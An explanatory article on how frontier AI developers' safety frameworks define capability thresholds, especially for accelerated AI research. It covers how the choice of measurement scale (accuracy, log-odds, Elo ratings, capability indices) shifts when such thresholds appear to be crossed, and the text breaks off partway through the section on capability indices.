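# How the choice of scale and trend line changes when AI capability thresholds are triggered

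## What safety frameworks measure and when they act

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, sets out which capabilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, how the company will test for them, and what it will do once a model has them. Most frameworks cover helping people make biological or chemical weapons, helping with cyber attacks, and automating AI research. Automated research worries developers because it could speed up the arrival of every other capability.

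Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first company to publish such a document, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. OpenAI followed in December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The companies adopted all three voluntarily, but California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require something similar of frontier developers.

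Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its policy, describes the original idea as a conditional commitment to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. That level is called a capability threshold. Writing thresholds down proved easier than telling whether a model had reached them. After two and a half years, Anthropic reported that preset levels were far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results remained ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

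### From a test score to a decision

Suppose a developer has a test of 200 questions on some dangerous skill, and its experts think a model that answers 80% correctly would need stronger safeguards. Three successive models, six months apart, score 50%, 56% and 62%.

The developer first runs the test, and the score depends partly on how hard the testers try to get the model to do well. Models often do better when they reason in writing before answering, or when testers keep the best of several attempts. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked such basic techniques. The developer then chooses a scale for the result. It can report the percentage correct, convert scores into log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure), combine many tests into one index, or estimate the length of task the model can finish, measured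 in the hours a human would need.

The developer compares the model's score with the 80% mark or with the past trend, which here is a gain of 6 points every six months. It then projects when a model will reach 80%. The latest model is 18 points short, so at the past pace that would take 18 months.

The company also needs a rule for when to act. On a test with only 200 questions, a score of 62% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, because the score depends partly on which questions were chosen. If the company has also set an early mark at 65%, it would not act yet under a rule based on the best estimate, but it would act now under a rule based on the top of the plausible range, 69%. OpenAI has used the more cautious kind of rule. After tests and expert assessments of one model, it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" and treated that as enough reason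 to respond.

The example illustrates most of the terms needed to describe the frameworks. A *level threshold* is based on what a model can do, such as answering 80% of the questions. A *rate threshold* is based on how fast capabilities are improving compared with a baseline. For example, the developer would reach a twofold rate threshold if scores had been rising by 12 points a year and then rose by 24. The *baseline period* is the span of past models whose trend serves as the normal rate, here the year in which scores rose from 50% to 62%. An *alert threshold* is a lower mark that gives warning before a model reaches the capability threshold, like the one at 65%. *Extrapolation* means continuing a past trend beyond the last measurement, which is how the developer arrived at its 18-month figure.

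Testing a level threshold takes only one model, but somebody has to build a test that captures the capability in question, which has become hard for AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". A rate threshold avoids this problem by measuring results, since progress ought to speed up if AI is doing much of the research. However, it detects a speed-up late, because the trend needs several models before a change of slope shows. By then, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) observes, the research that produced those models has already taken place.

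### Anthropic's doubled rate of progress

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on December 2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two routes to its threshold for automated research and development (R&D). One is a level: models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The other is a rate, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration" and for which it sets these conditions:

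- Anthropic observes or expects that AI capabilities in aggregate are improving at double the baseline rate. The new rate has to be double the rate that the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also double the fastest extended rate that it has observed without them. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
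- For that reason, a continuation of the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling a rate here means making as much progress in one year as two years would bring at baseline. Anthropic illustrates this with effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If training computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, effective compute grows 9-fold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so at the doubled rate effective compute grows about 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold. More generally, if effective compute grows by a factor *g* in a baseline year and by *G* in the year being examined, the speed-up is ln *G* / ln *g*.

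Anthropic arrived at this wording in stages. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower level covers automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one covers a dramatic acceleration in the rate of "effective scaling". In version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the baseline for the higher level is the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024, which the company put at roughly 35-fold growth in effective compute a year. Two years' progress in one year would then mean growth of about 35², or a little over a thousandfold.

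Version 3.0, in February 2026, kept the dates but defined progress more loosely. The test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either a doubled rate of improvement in AI capabilities or a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, dated April 2, 2026. In its public update log, the company describes the rewording as a clarification that does not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's own changelog it acknowledges "some substantive changes" to bring the text closer to what it had intended.

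The gap between the two readings is large. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple economic model. Better algorithms depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling labour speeds up algorithmic progress by only the square root of 2, about 1.4. Algorithms are also only one part of capability growth, since companies train on more computation each year. In Anthropic's example, computation and algorithms contribute equally to that growth, so under Cotra's model doubling researcher productivity raises the overall rate by about 20%. By the same calculation, doubling the overall rate requires algorithms to improve three times as fast and labour to become nine times as productive. Cotra's own range for labour productivity is four to nine times. The model is crude, but in any plausible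 version the threshold is reached far earlier under the productivity reading than under the capabilities reading, which is the one Anthropic chose.

Anthropic's July 2026 revision addressed the case where AI doubles the rate of progress but the trend line stays the same. Suppose capabilities used to rise by 10 points a year on some index. New ideas have since become harder to find, so the rise would now be 5 points without AI help, but it is 10 with it. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the slowdown from other causes might keep cancelling the speed-up from AI. The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. The new rate must therefore be double both the earlier rate and the rate expected without AI. Anthropic says in the same changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to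 operationalize".

Four months later, on November 10, 2026, the company declared the threshold met in an amended filing for its sale of shares. Zinner found no separate announcement. According to the filing, Anthropic based this judgement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on the measured performance of its existing models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the report on tests that accompanies a model's release), dated one day earlier, Anthropic judges that this model does not meet the threshold, though with uncertainty. Both statements can be true because the policy lets the company "observe or expect" the doubling.

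That phrase addresses the complaint about delay, since a company that may act on a forecast does not have to wait for the trend to bend. It also makes the decision depend on evidence that outsiders cannot see. The filing does not name the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had studied the company's research from the inside that autumn. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR lists forecasts of how future models will perform among the information it could not share.

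### OpenAI's fivefold mark and Google DeepMind's historical rates

OpenAI published the second version of its framework on April 15, 2025, and announced it in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each area that the company tracks. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches High for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. This is a productivity threshold, and Anthropic rejected that reading of its own threshold.

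OpenAI's Critical threshold stands for fully automated AI research and has two indicators. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a rate of progress in which a model brings about a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, which would take about four weeks at the faster pace.

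Five years' progress in one year is a much higher threshold than two years' progress in one. With Anthropic's illustrative baseline of ninefold growth a year, effective compute would multiply by 81 in a year at the doubled rate and by 9⁵, or about 59,000, in a year at the fivefold rate. OpenAI requires the fivefold rate to last only several months, so the total progress required depends on how many months "several" means. Three months at that rate would bring 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, and six months would bring 30.

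The post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* mainly objects that about three years of effective progress could accumulate before the lagging indicator is met. This objection applies only to the lagging indicator. The leading indicator could be met sooner, if people can agree on what counts as outperforming a research scientist. The post also objects that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor a way to establish that two improvements are equivalent. This seems right, because an evaluator cannot determine from the single example of o1 and o3 whether the gap between a later pair of models is larger or smaller.

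The two thresholds also have different consequences. Reaching High triggers security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical. Until it does, the framework requires the company to halt further development if a model reaches Critical. A company facing such a drastic response has reason to want the threshold far away and a mild warning well before it. The commentary considered High an adequate warning because models below it are not frightening in this area.

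Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version of the company's framework in September 2025, and Google DeepMind updated their post on April 17, 2026. In the September wording, the level for accelerating AI research is reached when developers have used a model to speed up AI development and AI progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates. A companion level covers fully automating the work of any Google team that is trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. The acceleration level has no number for "substantially" and no dates for "historical", so of the three rate thresholds it leaves the most to evaluators' judgment and is the hardest for outsiders to check.

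Google DeepMind is the most explicit about warnings. It plans "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold that should be triggered if a model might reach the critical level before the company next runs the tests. Setting that threshold requires a forecast, written down or not, of how far models will advance between one round of testing and the next.

### How often the developers look

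The early frameworks tied the testing schedule to a measure of progress. Under its first policy, Anthropic tested again after every fourfold rise in effective compute, or after three months of improvements made after the main training run (further training, better prompting, better tools). The company also wanted its tests to trigger a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous capability.

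Together, the two numbers determine the worst-case lead time, which is the time between a warning and the crossing of the threshold. A model that scores just below the alarm level grows at most fourfold by the next test, so it is still at least a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 short of the threshold when the alarm sounds. At ninefold growth a year, closing that gap takes a little over two months. If the rate of progress doubles, the lead time halves to about one month.

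OpenAI's first framework called for testing at every twofold rise in effective compute, and Google DeepMind's first version aimed to test at every sixfold rise and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. How long a given rise takes depends on how fast effective compute is growing. The table shows this for Anthropic's illustrative rate of ninefold a year, its older estimate of 35-fold a year, and a doubling of the ninefold rate.

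| Rise in effective compute that prompts a new test | At 9-fold growth a year | At 35-fold growth a year | At 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.8 months | 2.3 months | 1.9 months |
| 4-fold | 7.6 months | 4.7 months | 3.8 months |
| 6-fold | 9.8 months | 6.0 months | 4.9 months |

A trigger set in units of compute is therefore reached sooner when progress speeds up, unlike a calendar date. The drawback is that the developer must be able to estimate effective compute.

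In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. The company had just finished a round of evaluations three days late. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, acknowledging that its tests in one domain had never been designed to establish it and that the techniques of the time could not support confident predictions of that kind. Instead, it relied on rough predictions and observation. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities rose smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

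Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Anthropic judges whether a model is significantly more capable, and the policy sets no compute multiple. If the company concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to add an analysis.

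### The European duty to forecast

Company frameworks mostly leave the forecast implicit, but the European Union explicitly asks for it in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety and security chapter agree to divide each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, into measurable tiers based on what models can do. At least one tier must be beyond what the model in question has reached.

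Signatories must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other developers. Signatories must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. Anthropic addresses legal requirements like this in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so its Responsible Scaling Policy contains no such timetable.

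The duty to state assumptions is useful because the Code does not prescribe how to make the forecast. In the invented case above, a straight line through the three scores as percentages puts the crossing 18 months away. A straight line through the same scores in log-odds puts it 22 months away, and a signatory could defend either date.

### What the texts leave open

None of the three companies specifies a scale in its rate threshold. Anthropic's policy refers to aggregate capabilities and explains doubling in terms of effective compute, but it does not name the index to use. In practice, the company uses its own variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. OpenAI's threshold is stated in generations and Google DeepMind's in "AI progress". A doubling on one of these scales is not necessarily a doubling on another.

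The baseline is even less precisely defined. Anthropic's older estimate for 2018–2024 was 35-fold growth a year, while its later illustration uses ninefold. On a log scale, 81-fold growth in a year is exactly twice the ninefold baseline but only 1.24 times the 35-fold one. Anthropic's measured speed-up for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, was above or below twofold depending on when the company assumed the old trend ended. Even accounts of the same study differ on the comparison period. Cotra says METR found that progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as in the previous twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, which is seven months longer.

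None of the companies commits to a curve or to a list of the models that belong on it. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at publicly released models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged slope. He argues that this reading is hard to sustain after adding the models Anthropic had kept for internal use, which raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Whether the data show a jump or a steeper slope matters for a threshold meant to catch self-reinforcing acceleration, because a single jump need not lead to another.

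Anthropic's threshold requires the company to "observe or expect" a doubling but does not specify how sure it must be. METR estimates the speed-up at Anthropic at about 2, with an interval that Mowshowitz gives as roughly 1.3 to 3. If the whole interval must lie above 2, the threshold is far off. If the company must act unless it can safely rule out 2, it should have acted some time ago. The best estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, as it was in the summer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company's models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration below a factor of 2. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the company's private version implied 1.97.

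## Raw accuracy and log-odds

Most tests of AI models count the tasks a model gets right. Dividing that count by the number of tasks gives the model's accuracy, *p*, which is the most familiar scale and the easiest to read. Accuracy is less informative near 0% and 100%. A model that scores 0% may be close to solving the easiest task or far from it, which statisticians call a floor effect. Near 100% there is a ceiling effect, because the score has almost no room to rise even if the model keeps improving. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out that slowing scores on a nearly solved test therefore do not prove that AI progress is slowing.

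The floor can be above 0% and the ceiling below 100%. On questions with four options, guessing scores 25% on average. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a perfect model scores about 95%.

The usual remedy is to convert accuracy into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds of success. At 50% the odds are even and the log-odds are 0. An accuracy of 73% corresponds to log-odds of about 1, 88% to about 2, and 27% to about −1. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and they stretch the two ends of the accuracy scale. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04, while going from 1% to 2% or from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. This makes some sense, since a model that goes from 1% to 2% has doubled its successes and one that goes from 98% to 99% has halved its errors.

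When log-odds rise steadily, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly again near the top. Item response theory, the statistical method behind most capability indices, usually assumes the same curve.

### Four dates from two scores

Suppose a model scores 1% on a test of some dangerous skill, its successor scores 3% six months later, and the capability threshold is 50%. The developer wants to know when a model will cross the threshold if progress stays steady. The answer depends on whether "steady" means equal gains in raw accuracy or equal gains in log-odds every six months.

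On raw accuracy, the family gained 2 points in six months and has 47 to go. At that rate, the remaining gain would take 141 months, or nearly 12 years.

In log-odds, the family moved from −4.60 to −3.48, a gain of 1.12. The threshold is at 0, so the family has 3.48 left to gain, which takes 3.1 periods, or 19 months, at the same rate.

The probit scale is similar to log-odds. It converts each percentage into a position on the normal (bell) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. On this scale, the family moved from −2.33 to −1.88 and needs to rise another 1.88, which takes 25 months.

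The developer could also notice that accuracy tripled and assume that it will keep tripling every six months. In that case it reaches 50% after 15 months.

| Assumed to be steady | Gain in six months | Still to go | Months until 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 points | 47 points | 141 |
| Probit | 0.45 | 1.88 | 25 |
| Log-odds | 1.12 | 3.48 | 19 |
| Logarithm of accuracy (exponential growth) | 1.10 | 2.81 | 15 |

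The 141-month date is the hardest to believe, because the straight line behind it, extended backwards, reaches 0% three months before the first model and then goes negative. The exponential curve reaches 100% after 19 months, so it must bend before then. Log-odds and probit both stay between 0% and 100% and nearly match through the middle of the range. They diverge in the tails, where this example begins, and Lewis considers AI test results there too noisy to show which curve is right.

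Noise is a serious problem at scores this low. On a 200-question test, 1% is two correct answers and 3% is six. If the first model had answered one more question correctly by luck, the log-odds projection would move from 19 months to 29, a bigger change than switching from log-odds to probit makes.

### Speeding up or slowing down

A rate threshold depends on the slope ratio, which is the recent rate of improvement divided by the baseline rate. The choice of scale can determine whether this ratio is above or below 1. For example, suppose three models released at equal intervals score 50%, 70% and 85%. Accuracy rose by 20 points and then by 15, so progress slowed, with a slope ratio of 0.75. In log-odds, the scores are 0, 0.85 and 1.73, and the gains are 0.85 and 0.89, so progress sped up slightly, with a slope ratio of 1.05. On the probit scale, the gains are 0.52 and 0.51, so progress was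 almost steady.

These differences are small, but they grow as scores approach the ceiling. If three models score 90%, 93% and 97%, the slope ratio is 1.3 in accuracy and 2.3 in log-odds. A company with a twofold rate threshold would have crossed it in log-odds but remained well short of it in accuracy.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Many tests give credit only for a complete solution. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and mistakes are independent of each other. A model that gets each step right with probability *r* then completes the task with probability *r*²⁰. Three models with step reliabilities of 90%, 95% and 98% complete 12%, 36% and 67% of such tasks. Someone who sees only the completion rates would see rapid progress, although step reliability rose by just 8 percentage points. Longer tasks make the effect more extreme. With 100 steps, the same three models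 would complete about 0.003%, 0.6% and 13% of tasks.

Switching to log-odds does not settle whether these models are improving faster, because the answer also depends on whether the test scores steps or whole tasks:

| Measure | Three models | Gains | Progress is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per step | 90%, 95%, 98% | 5 and 3 points | slowing |
| Log-odds per step | 2.20, 2.94, 3.89 | 0.75 and 0.95 | speeding up |
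| Accuracy on whole tasks | 12%, 36%, 67% | 24 and 31 points | speeding up |
| Log-odds on whole tasks | −1.98, −0.58, 0.70 | 1.40 and 1.28 | slowing |

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about this effect for years under the name of emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. If dangerous skills emerged this way, an alert threshold might give no warning, because models could go from scoring near zero to passing the capability threshold between one test and the next.

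Three-digit addition is a well-known example of an apparent leap in accuracy. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models, and by about 19 between the second and third. Measured in log-odds, improvement slowed instead, from 1.9 per doubling to 1.0.

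Wei and colleagues had warned that exact-match scoring, which requires the whole answer to be right, could disguise gradual gains. On six tasks, they found that models assigned increasing probability to the right answer while their scores were still close to chance. But they considered the scoring method at best an incomplete explanation for abrupt gains, since these also appeared on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to get wrong.

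In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the stronger argument that the metric creates most of the apparent suddenness. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. In the paper's simple mathematical model, the chance *q* of getting one token right rises smoothly with the number of parameters *N*:

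*q* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), with *c* > 0 and α < 0

If a model gets each token right with probability *q*, an answer of *L* tokens has a probability of about *q*ᴸ of being entirely right. As *q* increases, this probability stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, while the expected number of wrong tokens, about *L*(1 − *q*), falls smoothly.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. For the longer answers, accuracy jumped with model size. When they rescored the same answers by the number of tokens that needed correcting, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models sometimes got a sum right, so part of the apparent floor came from having too few questions. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed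 emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives full credit or none.

Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724, a model that writes 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also object that a logarithmic axis hides a rise in accuracy from under 10% to nearly 100%, which they regard as a real jump. But whether such a rise counts as a jump depends on the scale. Their objection about arithmetic is stronger, because a smooth metric is useful for forecasting only if it tracks what the evaluator is worried about.

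Later experiments found abrupt changes that persisted under a smoother metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes and tested them repeatedly during training. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed at about 25% until the training loss (the model's average error at predicting text) fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. The researchers found the same bend when they measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which is a continuous quantity. Performance rose gradually once it started to improve, but the flat results before that point gave evaluators no slope to extrapolate.

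Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, explained sudden jumps differently, by chance variation between training runs. They partly reset a small language model in 80 random ways and retrained each copy on a mixture that was 10% exam questions. The copies fell into two clusters. Some scored near 0% on MMLU because they never learned to answer in the required format, and the others scored 25% or more. The same clusters appeared under a continuous measure of error. In experiments with small models trained to add numbers, the share of successful runs mostly rose smoothly with model size, even though each run either mastered the skill or failed. A curve with one run at each size can therefore jump or climb steadily by chance. The experiments used small models, but the finding is a concern for frontier developers because they can rarely afford to repeat a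 full training run.

Other evidence points toward gradual change. Sun and Wang analyzed more than 5,000 openly available models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, according to Berti and colleagues. But averaging over so many models could blur jumps that happen in each of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. It is still unclear which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

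### A scoring rule that reverses the direction

In the dispute over emergence, both sides agree that larger models do better. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a task where even that depends on the scoring. They asked language models to forecast quantities in a simulated strategy game, such as the size of a civilisation's treasury, and used two standard scoring rules:

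- The Brier score applies to yes-or-no questions. It is (*f* − *y*)², where *f* is the probability that the model gave to "yes" and *y* is 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if not.
- The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies to a forecast of a whole range of outcomes. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible cut-off, so a forecast that is far too high costs much more than one that is slightly too high.

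More capable models forecast better on yes-or-no questions, with a correlation of 0.45 between general capability and accuracy. At the longest horizon, more capable models did worse on questions about amounts, with a correlation of −0.42. The question format did not cause the difference. When the researchers converted forecasts of amounts into yes-or-no forecasts for the four quantities most prone to decline, the same outputs gave a correlation of +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.50 under CRPS.

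An invented case shows how this can happen. Two models forecast a treasury that will end up at 120. A cautious model gives an 80% chance that it will exceed 100 and a bolder one gives 90%, so the bolder one gets the better Brier score (0.01 against 0.04, where lower is better). But the cautious model put the top of its plausible range at 200, while the bolder one extrapolated the treasury's exponential growth and put it at 5,000. CRPS penalises the bolder model heavily for that upper range. Merrill and colleagues found this pattern when growth accelerates and then breaks. In simulated epidemics the correlation was −0.62, while in a control series with steady growth and a similar crash it was +0.61. The pattern also appeared in historical measles data but not in influenza data. At the shortest horizon in the game, the more capable models did better under CRPS too.

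Both rules are sound. The Brier score suits decisions that depend on one cut-off, while CRPS suits decisions where the size of the error matters, such as how many hospital beds to prepare. A developer that tracked forecasting ability with only one of them could report steady progress or steady decline from the same models, depending on which it chose.

### Right once or right every time

Another choice is how often a model has to succeed before it gets credit. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly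 to get credit, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of them reached 92.4%, and Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Much of the drop comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each question, gets all four right 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. The stricter score is still useful because it separates models near the ceiling. The five best models are within about 2 points of each other on single tries but 12 points apart on whole families. Weaker models drop much further. Across all 18 models, the gap between getting at least one question in a family right and getting all four right ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

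The scores do not describe simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five somewhat older models had failed it in four tries, and 73% of the remaining wrong answers involved visual perception.

Ordinary benchmarks show a similar spread. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares the results of 21 models on questions asked in several different wordings:

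| Benchmark (median model) | Right on the original wording | Right on every wording | Right on at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% |

If a company had set a level threshold at 80% on MATH-500, the median model would be above it under the usual scoring, but 11 percentage points below it if a problem counted as solved only when the model answered every wording of it correctly.

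### Which scale suits which purpose

Raw accuracy is defensible when the percentage itself is what matters, such as the share of a company's programming tasks that a model can complete. It is also adequate for short projections in the middle of the range, where log-odds rise almost linearly with accuracy. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 in log-odds, and going from 60% to 70% adds 0.44.

Log-odds are the better choice when scores move from one end of the range toward the other. The case for them is strongest when all the questions separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply, because the same improvement in ability then adds the same amount to the log-odds of a correct answer on every question. Evaluators should correct for guessing before converting accuracy to log-odds. On four-option questions, 30% is one fifteenth of the way from pure guessing (25%) to a perfect score, so the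 corrected accuracy is 6.7% and the log-odds fall from −0.85 to −2.64. Log-odds also magnify noise near the ends of the range. On a 200-question test, their standard error is 0.14 at an accuracy of 50% and 0.41 at 97%, so an apparent acceleration near the ceiling may be due to a few questions.

Lewis's deeper objection is that neither scale measures capability itself. For an autopilot, nearly all the value lies in eliminating the last fraction of a percent of errors. For scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could be transformative. The same 5 points can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the use and on where in the range they fall. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests instead tracking concrete milestones and comparing sample outputs from successive models.

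Rare successes need particular care when a model could help someone do harm, because a person who can try many times and recognize a success needs only one. In the example that began at 1% and 3%, 50 independent attempts give the first model a 39% chance of at least one success and the second a 78% chance. If the 50% threshold refers to someone with 50 attempts, the second model has already crossed it, and all four projected dates are too late. The strict score suits work that a single mistake would ruin, as it might when a model runs a long research project unattended.

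While successes are rare, log-odds and the logarithm of accuracy show almost the same gain (1.12 and 1.10 in the example), so either will do for a short projection. Neither is defined at a score of zero, though a model that fails all 200 questions could still have a true success rate of up to about 1.5%. Evaluators can address this by collecting more data, as Schaeffer and colleagues did when they found that models that had seemed unable to add occasionally got sums right. They can run each task many times, give credit for intermediate steps, or record the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. Any of these can reveal progress while the headline score is still zero.

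## Elo ratings and capability indices

Floor and ceiling effects make most AI tests useful for a few years at best, so evaluators have to chain comparisons together to put GPT-4 and a model from 2026 on one scale. Chess organisers have long done this with Elo ratings. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies nearly the same mathematics to AI benchmarks.

### How an Elo rating works

Every player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. If player A leads player B by *d* points, then:

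P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With equal ratings, each player wins half the time. A lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated player a 64% chance of winning, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, because 10^(100/400) is 1.78. A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, or 91%. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by 10, so a lead of 800 points gives odds of 100 to 1.

After each game, both ratings move by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. Suppose A leads B by 100 points and a game can move a rating by at most 20 points. A had a 64% chance of winning, so a win raises A's rating by 20 × 0.36, or about 7 points, and a loss lowers it by 20 × 0.64, or about 13. B's rating moves equally far in the other direction. Over many games, the ratings settle where the predicted chances match the results. Chatbot leaderboards such as LMArena use the same idea, with people voting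 for the better of two answers.

Lewis grants that converting each Elo rating *R* into a strength of 10^(*R*/400) gives a true scale of winning odds. A player with twice the strength has twice the odds against any opponent.

An Elo rating has meaning only relative to its pool of opponents. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, and 1,400 on one leaderboard is not comparable with 1,400 on another unless some players appear on both. The gap between two models also depends on the questions they are asked. Suppose judges prefer one chatbot's answers to another's 55% of the time on easy questions and 75% of the time on hard ones. The two chatbots would be 35 Elo points apart on a leaderboard that used the easy questions and 191 points apart on one that used the hard questions. If a leaderboard's users gradually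 switched to harder questions, the gaps between models could widen even though the models had not changed.

### Test questions as opponents

A test can replace the human opponent. A model that answers a question correctly has beaten it, and a model that fails has lost to it. The simplest form of item response theory, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives the chance of success as:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

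This is the Elo formula in different units. One unit of ability equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. A model that gets 50% of questions of equal difficulty right has the same rating as those questions, and one that gets 91% right is rated 400 Elo points above them.

The Rasch model assumes that all questions separate strong AI models from weak ones equally sharply (that is, they have equal discrimination). Real questions differ, so most applications add a slope for each question. This fits the data better, but a unit of ability no longer adds the same amount to the log-odds of a correct answer on every question.

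### How Epoch AI builds its index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the version with slopes to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

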